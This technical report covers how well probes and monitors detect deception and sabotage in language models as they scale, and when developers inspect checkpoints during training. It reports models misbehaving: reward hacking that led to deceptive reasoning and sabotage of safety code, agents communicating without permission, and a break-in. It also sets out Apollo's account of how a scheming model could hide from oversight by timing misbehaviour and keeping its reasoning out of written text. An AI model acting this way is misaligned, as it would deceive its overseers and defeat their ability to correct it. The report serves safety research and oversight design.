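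By these measures, detection usually improves with model size when researchers instruct the model to deceive. Boxo and colleagues trained probes that were close to chance on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 70–80% accurate on models with 7 and 14 billion. On a 7-billion-parameter model trained for reasoning, the probes were more than 90% accurate.

In a much wider comparison, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. For *Did you lie?*, they asked trivia questions that each model could answer correctly, and used 64 prompts to make it lie. One detector was another AI that read the model's chain of thought, two were probes, and the fourth used the model's answers to unrelated questions. All four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and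 0.71.

Probes for sabotage show a similar pattern. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents an ordinary task and, in some cases, secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task. After each action, they inserted a question (such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for) and an answer, then probed the activations. Across nine models, every type of probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family. On Kimi K3, the largest model, two complex probes that combined information from many layers and words reached an AUROC of 0.98, while a set of simple linear probes reached only 0.89. On the other larger models, all the probe types scored within 0.05 of one another, so a developer who had tested only those models would have had little reason to prefer the complex probes.

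Prompted lies are convenient for testing because researchers know when they occur, but a model that has learned to lie during training is more dangerous. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to conceal something. One treats the user as a woman, using feminine forms when it translates her sentences into French, but claims not to know her gender when she asks. On these models, the median balanced accuracy of the Apollo probe, a linear probe, fell from 0.85 to 0.52. The Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the activations while the model answers whether it has just lied, fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Reading the chain of thought still worked well, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected cases in which the written reasoning revealed the lie.

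To find the cause of the drop, the researchers prompted an unaltered model to conceal the user's gender. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so training the behaviour into the model had probably made the lie harder for that probe to detect. The Apollo probe did badly even on the prompted model, which suggests that it could not handle this type of lie at all. A scaling curve for one probe on one kind of lie may therefore poorly predict results for another probe or another kind of lie.

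Better probes have recovered much of the loss. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from the AI Security Institute's study. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the models and 0.63 on the worst. A simpler measure, the probability that the model assigned to admitting the lie, did about as well. All eight models had 27 billion parameters, as did the 13 in the earlier study, so there is hardly any evidence about how detection changes with model size for lies that researchers have trained into a model.

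Some models also tell lies that nobody planted for research. Models developed in China sometimes repeat the government's position on sensitive political questions even though they can answer truthfully. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on six such models, and every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. This is encouraging because the falsehoods came from ordinary development, but the researchers left out answers that were neither clearly truthful nor clearly deceptive, which made the test easier.

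A monitor can also have a high AUROC and still miss many bad cases. AUROC averages performance over every threshold, but a monitor in use has only one, usually strict enough to keep false alarms rare. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor that used AI agents' activations together with their visible behaviour had an AUROC of 0.957, but it caught only 64% of bad cases when the false alarm rate had to stay below 5%. At a limit of 10% it caught 74%, short of the 80% that the researchers had required in advance.

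A probe's measured detection rate also depends on how researchers set its threshold. The original study of the Apollo probe reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a false alarm rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code calculated the threshold differently from the paper. With the correct calculation, the probe caught 73%. A developer comparing model sizes therefore has to set the threshold the same way at every size and report the false alarm rate each time.

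### Behaviours that small models do not show

These comparisons are impossible if the small models lack the behaviour. Chinchilla's ability to name the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is a well-documented example. With four options, guessing gives 25%. Chinchilla models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 68%. When Lieberum and colleagues scored the 7-billion-parameter model on the text of the answers instead, it reached 32%, so it had some of the knowledge but could not connect it to a letter. The smaller models had no working circuit for researchers to study, and the large improvement at 70 billion parameters could not have been predicted from the rise from 25% to 26%.

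The researchers think the ability appeared late because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, so a small model might learn it from more examples. A developer can also train a dangerous behaviour into a small model on purpose, although the mechanism may then differ from the one a larger model develops by itself. This is not always feasible. In one case Cooney and colleagues tried, a 27-billion-parameter model did not lie consistently enough to be useful, and they had to leave it out.

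Probes are harder to compare across model sizes when smaller models are less able to produce the behaviour being tested. When Boxo and colleagues asked models to argue for wrong answers, a judge classified 66.5% of the responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model as deceptive, compared with 79.2% at 14 billion. Their probes may therefore have improved partly because the larger models produced better examples of deception. Behaviours can also become rarer with size, as the politically motivated falsehoods did in larger Qwen3.5 models, which leaves testers with fewer cases for estimating a detection rate.

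If only the newest model shows a behaviour, the developer has a single measurement of how well the tools work on it and can't establish a trend. The tools may still work on the next model, but the developer would have to base that prediction on general experience with other behaviours.

### Extrapolating to an untested size

Suppose a developer finds that a probe detects 95%, 93%, 90% and 88% of deceptive cases in models with 1, 3, 10 and 30 billion parameters, always at the same false alarm rate. The developer wants to know what share it would detect in a model with 300 billion.

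Each of these sizes is roughly three times the one before, so the developer can treat them as equal steps, numbered 1 to 4. The next sizes in the series are 100 billion and 300 billion, which makes 300 billion step 6. The straight line that fits the four results best is

detection rate = 97.5 − 2.4 × step,

which gives about 83% at step 6. The results lie very close to this line, never more than 0.3 percentage points away. The standard formula for a 95% prediction interval combines that scatter (a standard deviation of 0.32 points) with the distance from the data:

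4.30 × 0.32 × √(1 + 1/4 + 3.5²/5) ≈ 2.6.

The 4.30 allows for having only four results, and the 3.5 is the distance from the middle of the data, step 2.5, to step 6. The interval therefore runs from roughly 80% to 86%.

This interval is narrower than the data support. If the developer tested the probe on 200 deceptive cases at each model size, chance alone would typically move each result by about 2 points. It would then be luck that all four results fell within 0.3 points of a line, and using that small scatter in the formula makes the estimate look too precise. Using a standard deviation of 2 points instead widens the interval to about 76–91%.

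More test cases would solve that problem, but they would not help with a change of mechanism. The formula assumes that the line continues to 300 billion parameters and that the results there scatter around it as before. Suppose that models above 100 billion parameters represent deception in layers the probe does not read. The probe's detection rate might then drop to 20%, or to no better than its false alarm rate. The four measurements would be the same whether or not this change was coming, so they cannot be used alone to estimate how likely it is. The interval describes how far off the forecast might be if nothing important changes. If there is a one-in-five chance of a change that moves the result outside the interval, confidence in a 95% interval should fall to 76%.

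Published scores show how often such forecasts would have failed. Each forecast in the table below comes from a straight line fitted to the scores of the three smaller models, again treating the model sizes as equally spaced. The scores for the Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes are balanced accuracies from Cooney and colleagues, and those for evaluation awareness are AUROCs from Manek.

| Probe and model family | Three smaller models | Forecast for the next | Measured |
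|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, Qwen3 (4, 8, 14, then 32 billion) | 0.64, 0.74, 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Apollo, Gemma 4 (E2B, E4B, 26B, then 31B) | 0.79, 0.83, 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Apollo, Qwen3.5 (4, 27, 35, then 122 billion) | 0.89, 0.95, 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Did-You-Lie, Gemma 4 (same models) | 0.76, 0.82, 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Did-You-Lie, Qwen3.5 (same models) | 0.82, 0.93, 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
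| Evaluation awareness, Qwen 2.5 (0.5, 1.5, 3, then 7 billion) | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

Three of the six forecasts were within 0.04 of the result, and the others were off by 0.11 to 0.24. The forecasts are crude because the steps in model size are uneven and some of the models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. But the forecast with the largest error was based on the most regular trend. Among the Gemma 4 models, the Apollo probe performed best on the largest, and the Did-You-Lie probe performed worst on it.

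Models also differ in much besides parameter count. The Apollo probe scored 0.95 on Qwen 3.5 27B and 0.84 on Qwen 3.6 27B, a later version of the same size. A company that resumes training with a revised recipe would change both the version and the size at once.

Researchers have sometimes extrapolated with more confidence than this record justifies. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, a probe for evaluation awareness grows stronger with size according to a power law (a straight line on logarithmic axes). It proposes using this law to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. Only one of the four model families had more than two sizes. The study left out the Qwen models, which did not fit, on the grounds that they might have seen the test questions in training.

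Manek applied the same kind of probe and the same test to 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. In Qwen 2.5, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.79 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and recovered to 0.75 at 14 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily with size, from 0.76 to 0.59. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorised the questions, but could not rule out a broader familiarity with AI testing. He tested none of the four model families behind the original law, so the law may still hold for those four. It does not hold for language models in general, as it would need to for forecasting results in a new model.

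*DRIFT* (2026) similarly extrapolates to larger models, using results from a detector of false answers. As models grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters, the detector's AUROC stayed level on one set of questions and improved on another. The researchers therefore expect it to work even better on models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and they may be right, but they did not test this.

### Predicting the next size before testing it

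A developer can find out whether its forecasts deserve trust by making one about a model that it can test. In the invented example, it would keep a 100-billion-parameter model aside and proceed as follows:

1. Fix the whole method, including the probe's design and training data, the wording of any questions, the rule for choosing layers, and the rule for setting the threshold.
2. Use the four smaller models to predict the detection rate at 100 billion parameters, at a stated false alarm rate.
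3. Record the prediction, the interval and the result that would count as a failure, and give a dated copy to someone outside the team.
4. Have a separate group make deceptive and sound copies of the larger model, and run the same blind test on them as on the proxies.
5. Compare the result with the prediction and keep it on record, whether or not it is welcome.

The line predicts 85.5% at 100 billion, with an interval of about 79–92% after allowing for the sampling error of 200 cases. A result of 84% would support the trend, and the developer could add it to the data and forecast 300 billion from there, one step away instead of two. A result of 65% would mean that the trend had broken. The developer would then have to find out what had changed before forecasting further, because fitting a new curve through all five points would hide the failure.

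Choosing the method beforehand matters because researchers have many options and can easily favour the ones that turn out well. In the sabotage experiments, rewording the question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on a 2-billion-parameter model, but by no more than 0.06 on models of the same family with 9 billion or more parameters. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used a more specific question on their second benchmark, because the general one caused false alarms there. To compare detection rates, they set each threshold on the same episodes they used to measure detection. These choices are reasonable in research on what probes can achieve, but a developer making a forecast has to choose the question and the threshold rule before seeing any results from the larger model.

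The prediction should cover the mechanism as well as the detection rate. The developer can predict which layers will give the strongest signal and how the model's behaviour will change when researchers suppress the direction that the probe uses. If the detection rate matches the prediction but the strongest signal has moved from the last layers to the first, the probe has passed this time, but the developer has less reason to expect it to pass at the next model size.

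The number of deceptive copies limits what the test can establish. Measuring a detection rate of 85% to within 3 points takes about 550 independent cases. A developer can collect 550 lies from one deceptive copy, but they all come from the same training, so they are weak evidence about a model that became deceptive in another way. If the separate group makes 20 copies in different ways and the method flags all 20, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the method would catch more than 86% of models made in those ways. The copies should also differ in when they deceive. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to promote a fictional company to business customers and to deny doing so. Their probe caught 94% of its denials to those customers but only 2% of the same denials to users of the free service. The model behaved normally with the free users and perhaps did not represent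 itself as having the goal there.

One correct forecast could be luck, so the developer should repeat the exercise with different behaviours, probes and model families. Much of this is easy, because open models already exist in many sizes and anyone can withhold the largest from the forecasters. The developer must also decide in advance whether to measure the distance between models in parameters, effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) or scores on capability tests. Successful forecasts over threefold increases support a claim about the next threefold increase much better than a claim about a model 30 times larger.

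Before the run, the developer can check every forecast except the one for the new frontier model. It can still record that forecast in the same way, stating what result would count as a failure, and test it on copies of the first checkpoints capable of the behaviour.

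## Choosing when to examine the model during training

Once a run begins, the developer can check its forecasts against real checkpoints, but it cannot examine every checkpoint closely. A thorough inspection may take days, because researchers have to build probes for the new weights, fine-tune copies of the model to bring out hidden abilities, and interpret the results. Developers can schedule inspections by computation used, date, or stage of training, or inspect when a signal indicates that the model is changing.

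The best spacing between inspections depends on whether the property inspectors are looking for persists. If a model gains a dangerous ability and keeps it, the next inspection can still find it, although training may have continued for almost a full interval by then. But widely spaced inspections may miss signs of deception that appear for a while and then stop.

### Intervals based on compute

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months, whichever came first, even in the middle of a run. Effective compute includes algorithmic efficiency, so doubling both the computation and the efficiency of the algorithms counts as a fourfold increase. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI planned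 that year to test at a shorter interval, at least once per twofold increase, using copies of the model fine-tuned for dangerous capabilities.

A ratio makes more sense than a fixed amount because a model's loss tends to fall by a similar proportion each time compute grows by the same factor. If the developer last examined the model after C₀ arithmetic operations, and the ratio is r, the nth inspection after that comes at

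C₀ × rⁿ.

If a model is inspected at 10²⁶ operations and again each time the total quadruples, the next inspections fall at 4 × 10²⁶ and 1.6 × 10²⁷. A run that ends at 10²⁷ therefore gets only one more inspection, and 60% of its computation comes after it. Inspecting at each doubling instead adds inspections at 2, 4 and 8 × 10²⁶, so only 20% of the computation comes after the last one. In the worst case, a run ends just before the next inspection is due. If inspections occur each time the total grows by a factor of r, the share of computation after the last inspection is then almost 1 − 1/r, which is 75% for quadrupling and 50% for doubling.

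Examining a model each time its total training computation quadruples works poorly for RL. If the model is examined after 10²⁶ operations of pretraining and RL adds 20%, the total reaches only 1.2 × 10²⁶, so no examination happens during RL. RL would have to use three times as much computation as pretraining to trigger one. Yet OpenAI's agents began communicating without permission during RL.

A later version of Anthropic's rule partly addressed this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the frontier model evaluator METR, quotes version 2.2 of the policy, which measured the fourfold increase by performance on automated tests. Such tests can pick up gains from RL. The policy also required a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted these in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect.

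### What company policies and codes require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) bases its reporting schedule on the calendar and on how the company uses its models. The table compares it with earlier rules and with other policies and laws that METR excerpted in December 2025.

| Policy or law | When an assessment is due |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every fourfold increase in effective compute or three months, whichever is sooner |
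| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | A fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | A Risk Report every 3–6 months; extra analysis for a significantly more capable release, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |
| OpenAI, 2023 | At least every twofold increase in effective compute |
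| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Before frontier deployments and after unexpectedly large gains; at a chosen checkpoint during development if forecasts justify it |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | First external deployment, then versions with meaningful new capabilities; the end of pretraining or post-training may also trigger tests |
| Microsoft | During pretraining, after it and before deployment; at least every six months for later improvements |
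| Naver | Every three months, or sooner after a sixfold increase in performance |
| EU Code of Practice | Light tests at trigger points during development; a full assessment before release; an updated report at least every six months for a company's most capable models |
| California's SB 53 | Risk assessments reported by the time of release; summaries of risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule |

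Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved away from fixed compute intervals. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A rule that counts only training compute could miss such improvements, but the new approach gives OpenAI more discretion. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets European and Californian rules, states that risk assessment "may take place" during development. That wording allows inspections during a run without setting a minimum number.

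Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover its released models and any internally deployed models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. They need not cover an undeployed checkpoint, however much compute was used to train it. Anthropic also plans alignment assessments that make meaningful use of interpretability, but its reporting schedule does not tie them to particular points in a training run. The company may well inspect its models more often than the policy requires.

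The EU Code comes closest to requiring inspections during training. Companies that sign it agree to run light evaluations at suitable trigger points, which they can define by time, training compute or stage of development. If the results are worrying, they must broaden or deepen the assessment. But the signatories choose the trigger points, and the light evaluations do not have to meet the Code's standards for bringing out a model's full abilities, so a reassuring result from an automated test may understate what the checkpoint can do.

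A rule that sets inspections by calendar date is easy for outsiders to check, but serious problems can arise between inspections. OpenAI's agents were finding unauthorised ways to communicate in May and June 2026, and its models broke into Hugging Face in July. A company that inspects its models every three months and did so on 1 May would not have inspected them again until 1 August.

Boundaries between training stages are more natural inspection points, since the data and the objective change there. OpenAI applied this idea when it proposed safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. The company also monitors some training continuously, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. Continuous monitoring leaves no gaps between inspections, but it only covers what a model does on the tasks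 it is given. Researchers have to experiment on a checkpoint to learn how the model would behave in other situations, or whether a probe still works on it.

### How quickly a model can change

An early example of an abrupt change concerns induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. They help a model with in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, studied 34 language models during training. It measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

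In models with more than one layer, this advantage grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 units of loss early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed almost constant. Induction heads formed in the same period. For a model of fixed size, computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so most of the change took only one doubling of computation. A developer following a fourfold rule who inspected the model at 2 billion and 8 billion tokens would have seen it before and after the change but not during it.

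*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* uses this result to argue for OpenAI's original twofold rule over Anthropic's fourfold one. It says that in-context learning emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, and argues that another change in risk could happen within a threefold increase or less. If a change spans a factor w in compute, inspections are a factor r apart, and the change is equally likely to start anywhere on a logarithmic scale, the chance that an inspection falls within it is ln w / ln r, capped at 1. With a fourfold rule, that chance is 79% for a threefold change and 50% for a twofold one. A twofold rule would catch both in progress. Missing the change matters less if the new property persists, but the developer then finds it only after more training.

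Fine-tuning can change a model with far less computation. Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on data such as harmful medical advice. Some models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

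To study when misaligned behaviour began, the researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model through a single tiny adapter, a set of extra weights that adds one direction to the model's activations. Partway through training, that direction rotated sharply over a small number of steps. When they amplified the adapter's effect, misaligned behaviour also appeared suddenly at about that point. The training data consisted of only several thousand short examples, compared with about 18 trillion tokens for Qwen 2.5's pretraining, so the fine-tuning used too little compute to trigger an inspection at any plausible compute interval.

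Anthropic found a related change during RL on tasks it had used in real training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early so that the tests appeared to pass. They then trained the model on coding tasks they knew were vulnerable to such cheating.

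When the model learned to cheat, its scores on all the researchers' tests for misalignment rose sharply, although nobody had trained it to behave in the misaligned ways they tested for. When asked about its goals, the finished model reasoned deceptively in about half of its responses. When researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The planted documents and the choice of vulnerable tasks probably made cheating start sooner than it would in an ordinary run, so the study is better evidence that cheating and misalignment can emerge together than of how often they do.

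A developer could use such links to decide when to add inspections. The formation of induction heads produced a visible bump in the loss curve, and automated graders can often track the rate of cheating throughout an RL run. A developer might examine the model whenever the cheating rate doubles, as well as at fixed points in training. These signals are useful only if researchers already know which signal accompanies the dangerous change, so developers still need the inspections at fixed points to find problems that have no known signal.

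Saving many checkpoints lets the developer go back and find when a property appeared. Suppose an inspection finds a property at step 8,000 that was absent at step 4,000. Researchers can inspect the checkpoint halfway between them and keep halving the remaining gap, which narrows the onset to a 125-step interval after five more inspections. They can then study what the model was learning at that point. This search starts only if a scheduled inspection finds something. If a property appears at step 5,000 and disappears at step 7,000, researchers will miss it at both of the original inspections.

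### Why evidence of scheming may fade

Later training can hide a problem without removing it. In the Anthropic study, ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but the model remained misaligned when it acted as an agent. In a 2026 argument for third-party assessments of training runs, Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, suggests that scheming may likewise be visible midway through post-training but hidden by the end.

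Apollo is concerned with models that covertly pursue fairly stable goals across many tasks. It argues that a finished model of this kind escapes detection only if two conditions hold. The model must time its misbehavior well enough to do nothing flagrant while its developers have effective oversight, and its reasoning must be too obscure for them to work out how it would act in other circumstances.

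In the scenario Apollo finds most plausible, scheming arises during RL on long tasks. Suppose a model has acquired a goal of its own, and pursuing it openly would lower its reward on some tasks. The model may find that it scores better by doing what the grader rewards for now, to protect the goal. Each time this works, RL reinforces the strategy. The strategy is difficult at first, so the model has to work through it in its chain of thought, where developers can read it.

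This assumes that developers have not already made the written reasoning unreliable, for example by training the model to satisfy a grader that reads it. Apollo points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported models reasoning about their graders during training, and that this seems to increase as training continues. This is a sign that some of the relevant thinking appears in text, although reasoning about a grader is not scheming.

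Post-training might instead bring out a misaligned character the model learned from its pretraining data, such as a scheming AI from fiction. This would not require any written reasoning. Apollo still expects such a model to misbehave in many obvious ways before it learns what its developers can detect, and cites the reward hacking study as the most direct evidence.

As training continues, the developers penalise the misbehaviour they notice. The model may become good, or it may learn to misbehave only in the few situations where nobody has caught it. In the latter case, testers would have to convince an increasingly cautious model that oversight was ineffective when it was not. Apollo gives three reasons why the written evidence could fade as well:

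1. **The model no longer needs to write the reasoning down.** With practice, it can carry out a familiar strategy in its internal computation, and penalties for long answers encourage it to do so.
2. **Other training changes how it writes.** Training a model to give helpful, honest and harmless answers can also make its private reasoning sound more innocuous, even if developers exclude that reasoning from the training signal. Models already use euphemisms for misbehaviour.
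3. **Developers clean up the reasoning.** If they find alarming passages and respond by training on examples of nicer-looking reasoning, enough rounds of this amount to training the model to hide the evidence.

Apollo supports the first reason with a comparison from its own tests for covert action, in which GPT-5.6 wrote less often than GPT-5.5 about being tested. The newer model may have recognised the tests so easily that it didn't comment on them, or it may have recognised fewer of them. Researchers could try to tell which explanation is right by probing both models for evaluation awareness.

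Apollo gives a probability of slightly more than 50% that scheming will be detectable at some point in post-training and much harder to detect in the final model. It is less confident that written evidence will fade than that behavioural evidence will. Nobody has yet observed a model become a schemer of this kind in ordinary training, so the argument is based on related behaviour and on how RL works. Apollo also intends to assess training runs itself, so it has an interest in such assessments becoming standard practice.

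Some misbehaviour grows during training, as it did in OpenAI's RL run with unauthorised communication. Inspecting that model only in the middle of the run would have understated the problem. This is consistent with Apollo's argument, which is about models that learn to hide their misbehaviour. A developer that cannot tell in advance which kind of problem it has should inspect the model both in the middle and at the end of the run.

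Apollo accepts that its concern would disappear if interpretability could reliably detect schemers directly. Current probes are not good enough to do this, especially when a model has learned to lie during training. Checkpoints from the middle of the run could help improve them. If one writes openly about deceiving its grader, researchers can use those passages as labelled examples for a probe, then check whether the same internal signal persists in later checkpoints that no longer write about it.

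Inspecting a model early may also be safer. Apollo notes that a model that is capable and misaligned enough might escape during an evaluation, while an earlier checkpoint with the same tendencies might be too weak to do so.

### Inspecting pretraining and RL differently

Apollo considers scheming unlikely to arise during pretraining. Training a model to predict text encourages it to develop goals much less than training it to achieve goals does. A scheming model would also have to plan without a chain of thought, using only the internal computation behind each token. Because developers would have no chain of thought to read, Apollo sees no reason to expect them to detect scheming if it did arise in pretraining, without significant progress in interpretability.

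A developer should not rely heavily on a clean result from a deception test during pretraining. A model that will become deceptive during RL would probably still pass, and the test might miss deception in the rare case that it is already present. Pretraining inspections are more useful for checking whether abilities are growing as forecast and whether the company's security is still adequate for them. Researchers can also fine-tune copies of a checkpoint to deceive, then test whether their probes work at the new scale.

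Since abilities tend to grow with the logarithm of compute, it makes sense to inspect the model each time training compute has grown by a fixed factor. With a factor of four, a pretraining run of 10²⁶ operations might have inspections at about 6 × 10²⁴, 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The last inspection deserves the most effort because it examines the model that RL will start from and gives researchers a baseline for what RL changes.

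The developer should measure progress in RL from the start of that stage. If RL adds 20% to the run's computation, ten evenly spaced inspections are 2 × 10²⁴ operations apart. Under the fourfold rule, the next inspection after pretraining would come after 150 times that interval.

The number of inspections the developer needs depends on how long the evidence stays visible. Suppose signs of scheming are visible for 15% of an RL run, starting at an unknown point, and each inspection in that period has a 60% chance of detecting them. Suppose also that each inspection of a sound model has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and that errors at different inspections are independent.

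| Evenly spaced inspections in RL | Chance that at least one falls in the visible period | Chance of detecting the scheming | Chance of at least one false alarm if the model is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 36% | 19% |
| 10 | 100% | 72% | 40% |
| 20 | 100% | 94% | 64% |

The real benefit of going from 10 inspections to 20 would probably be smaller than this, because a probe that misses deception in one checkpoint is likely to miss it in the next. If the probe made the same errors throughout the visible period, the detection rate would stay at 60% with either number of inspections. Using several different tests at each inspection may therefore help more than inspecting more often. The developer also has to investigate each false alarm or stop a sound run.

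The company also has to decide whether to continue training during an inspection. Apollo expects assessments to cause little delay because they can run alongside training. Running them in parallel works if the aim is to inform a release decision, but a gate on training also has to limit what happens before the result arrives. If an inspection takes three days and RL lasts 60 days, the run advances by 5% in that time. The company can discard the extra training, but it cannot undo what the model did with access to tools during those three days. It might therefore let pretraining continue during inspections but pause RL for the most important ones.

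Developers also change RL runs as they go, for instance by repairing a faulty grader or adding new examples. They should save and examine a checkpoint before each change, especially if they intend to train on cleaner-looking reasoning. If Apollo is right, that checkpoint may contain clearer evidence of scheming than any later one.

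## Reading a checkpoint from the inside

To inspect a checkpoint, researchers usually compare it with an earlier one from the same run. A single checkpoint has far too many features to review one by one, and most of them have nothing to do with safety. A comparison narrows the search to what training has changed since the last inspection. It has five steps:

1. Fix a set of test inputs before the run.
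2. Give the same inputs to each checkpoint and record its internal activity.
3. Measure how far that activity differs from the previous checkpoint's.
4. Identify the features responsible for the difference.
5. Strengthen or suppress those features to find out whether they affect behaviour.

The inputs should include ordinary text as well as situations that tempt a model to misbehave. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* compares an early version of the model from post-training with the final one on scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and financial crime, with random chat questions and pretraining documents as controls. If a feature becomes stronger on every kind of text, training has probably changed something general, but a feature that becomes stronger only in the tempting scenarios is worth examining more closely.

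Researchers must also choose whether to record activity only while the model reads a prompt or also while it responds. Two checkpoints normally write different responses, so different features can be active simply because the text is different. For example, a checkpoint that writes "this looks like a test" will have features for testing active as it writes those words. Anthropic avoided this problem in one set of scenarios by recording activity on the prompts alone. However, such recordings can miss a feature that becomes active only once the model starts to act.

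For the third step, researchers can average the activations at each checkpoint and calculate the cosine between the two averages, as in the cat example. This takes little compute and shows when the model changed, but researchers can't tell from the cosine alone whether the model has learned French grammar or learned to deceive. For that, they need features that mean the same thing at both checkpoints.

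To compare features across checkpoints, researchers can apply one SAE to several checkpoints or train a crosscoder on all of them together. Training a separate SAE for each checkpoint doesn't allow a direct comparison, because feature 500 in one SAE has no connection with feature 500 in another. Matching up the features afterward is error-prone, since even SAEs trained on the same model differ.

### How a crosscoder follows features through training

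*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) used crosscoders to follow features through the pretraining of three open models, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, each with about 1 billion parameters. It studied grammar, not safety, and its main task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "have" rather than "has" after "The octopi".

They picked checkpoints around the points where accuracy or internal activity changed most. The Pythia checkpoints came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of two or three checkpoints at a time, using 400 million tokens from each model's training data or a close substitute.

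Let x_c be the activations that checkpoint c produces for one token. The crosscoder combines the activations from all the checkpoints into a single list of feature strengths, f:

f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

E_c is a table of learned weights for checkpoint c, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. From this shared list, the crosscoder reconstructs the activations of each checkpoint:

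x̂_c = Σ_i f_i d_{i,c} + b_c

Here f_i is the strength of feature i, d_{i,c} is its direction at checkpoint c, and b_c is another offset. Each feature has one strength for all the checkpoints but a separate direction at each one, so it keeps the same index i throughout training while its direction can turn, grow or shrink.

The crosscoder learns by reducing this loss:

L = Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖d_{i,c}‖

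The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for every active feature, proportional to its strength and to the length of its direction at each checkpoint. The constant λ sets the balance between the two, and Bayazit and colleagues raised it to 2 early in training. If a feature helps reconstruct only the later checkpoint, the crosscoder can lower the penalty by shrinking its direction at the earlier one towards zero.

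The lengths therefore indicate where a feature is present. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm is

‖d_{i,2}‖ / (‖d_{i,1}‖ + ‖d_{i,2}‖).

If the direction has length 0.2 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.6 at the later one, the result is 0.75, so the feature belongs mainly to the later checkpoint. A value near 0.5 means both checkpoints share the feature.

A feature can be present without helping the model with a particular task. To measure its contribution, the researchers used the indirect effect, which is based on

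m = log p(wrong word) − log p(correct word).

The indirect effect is the change in m when researchers set the feature to zero. Suppose a model gives "have" a probability of 0.6 and "has" 0.1, so m is about −1.8. Without the feature, the probabilities become 0.3 and 0.2, and m rises to about −0.4. The indirect effect is 1.4, and the positive sign means the feature was helping the model prefer "have". Switching off thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated all the effects together from the model's gradients at ten points between each feature's normal strength and zero.

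The relative indirect effect is the share of a feature's total effect that falls at each checkpoint:

RelIE_{i,c} = |IE_{i,c}| / Σ_k |IE_{i,k}|

In Pythia, feature 10523 responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers". Its relative indirect effects after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens are 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, where each value is the indirect effect at that checkpoint divided by the sum across all three. The feature's effect was therefore 34 times as large after 4 billion tokens as after 1 billion, and it had fallen by more than half by the end of training.

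The three shares would be the same if every effect were ten times as large. A feature with a share of 0.98 at the newest checkpoint may have become very influential, or it may have gone from no effect to a tiny one. The formula also ignores the sign of each effect, so the shares would not show that a feature had switched from restraining a behaviour to promoting it. In a safety inspection, researchers should report the original effects along with the shares.

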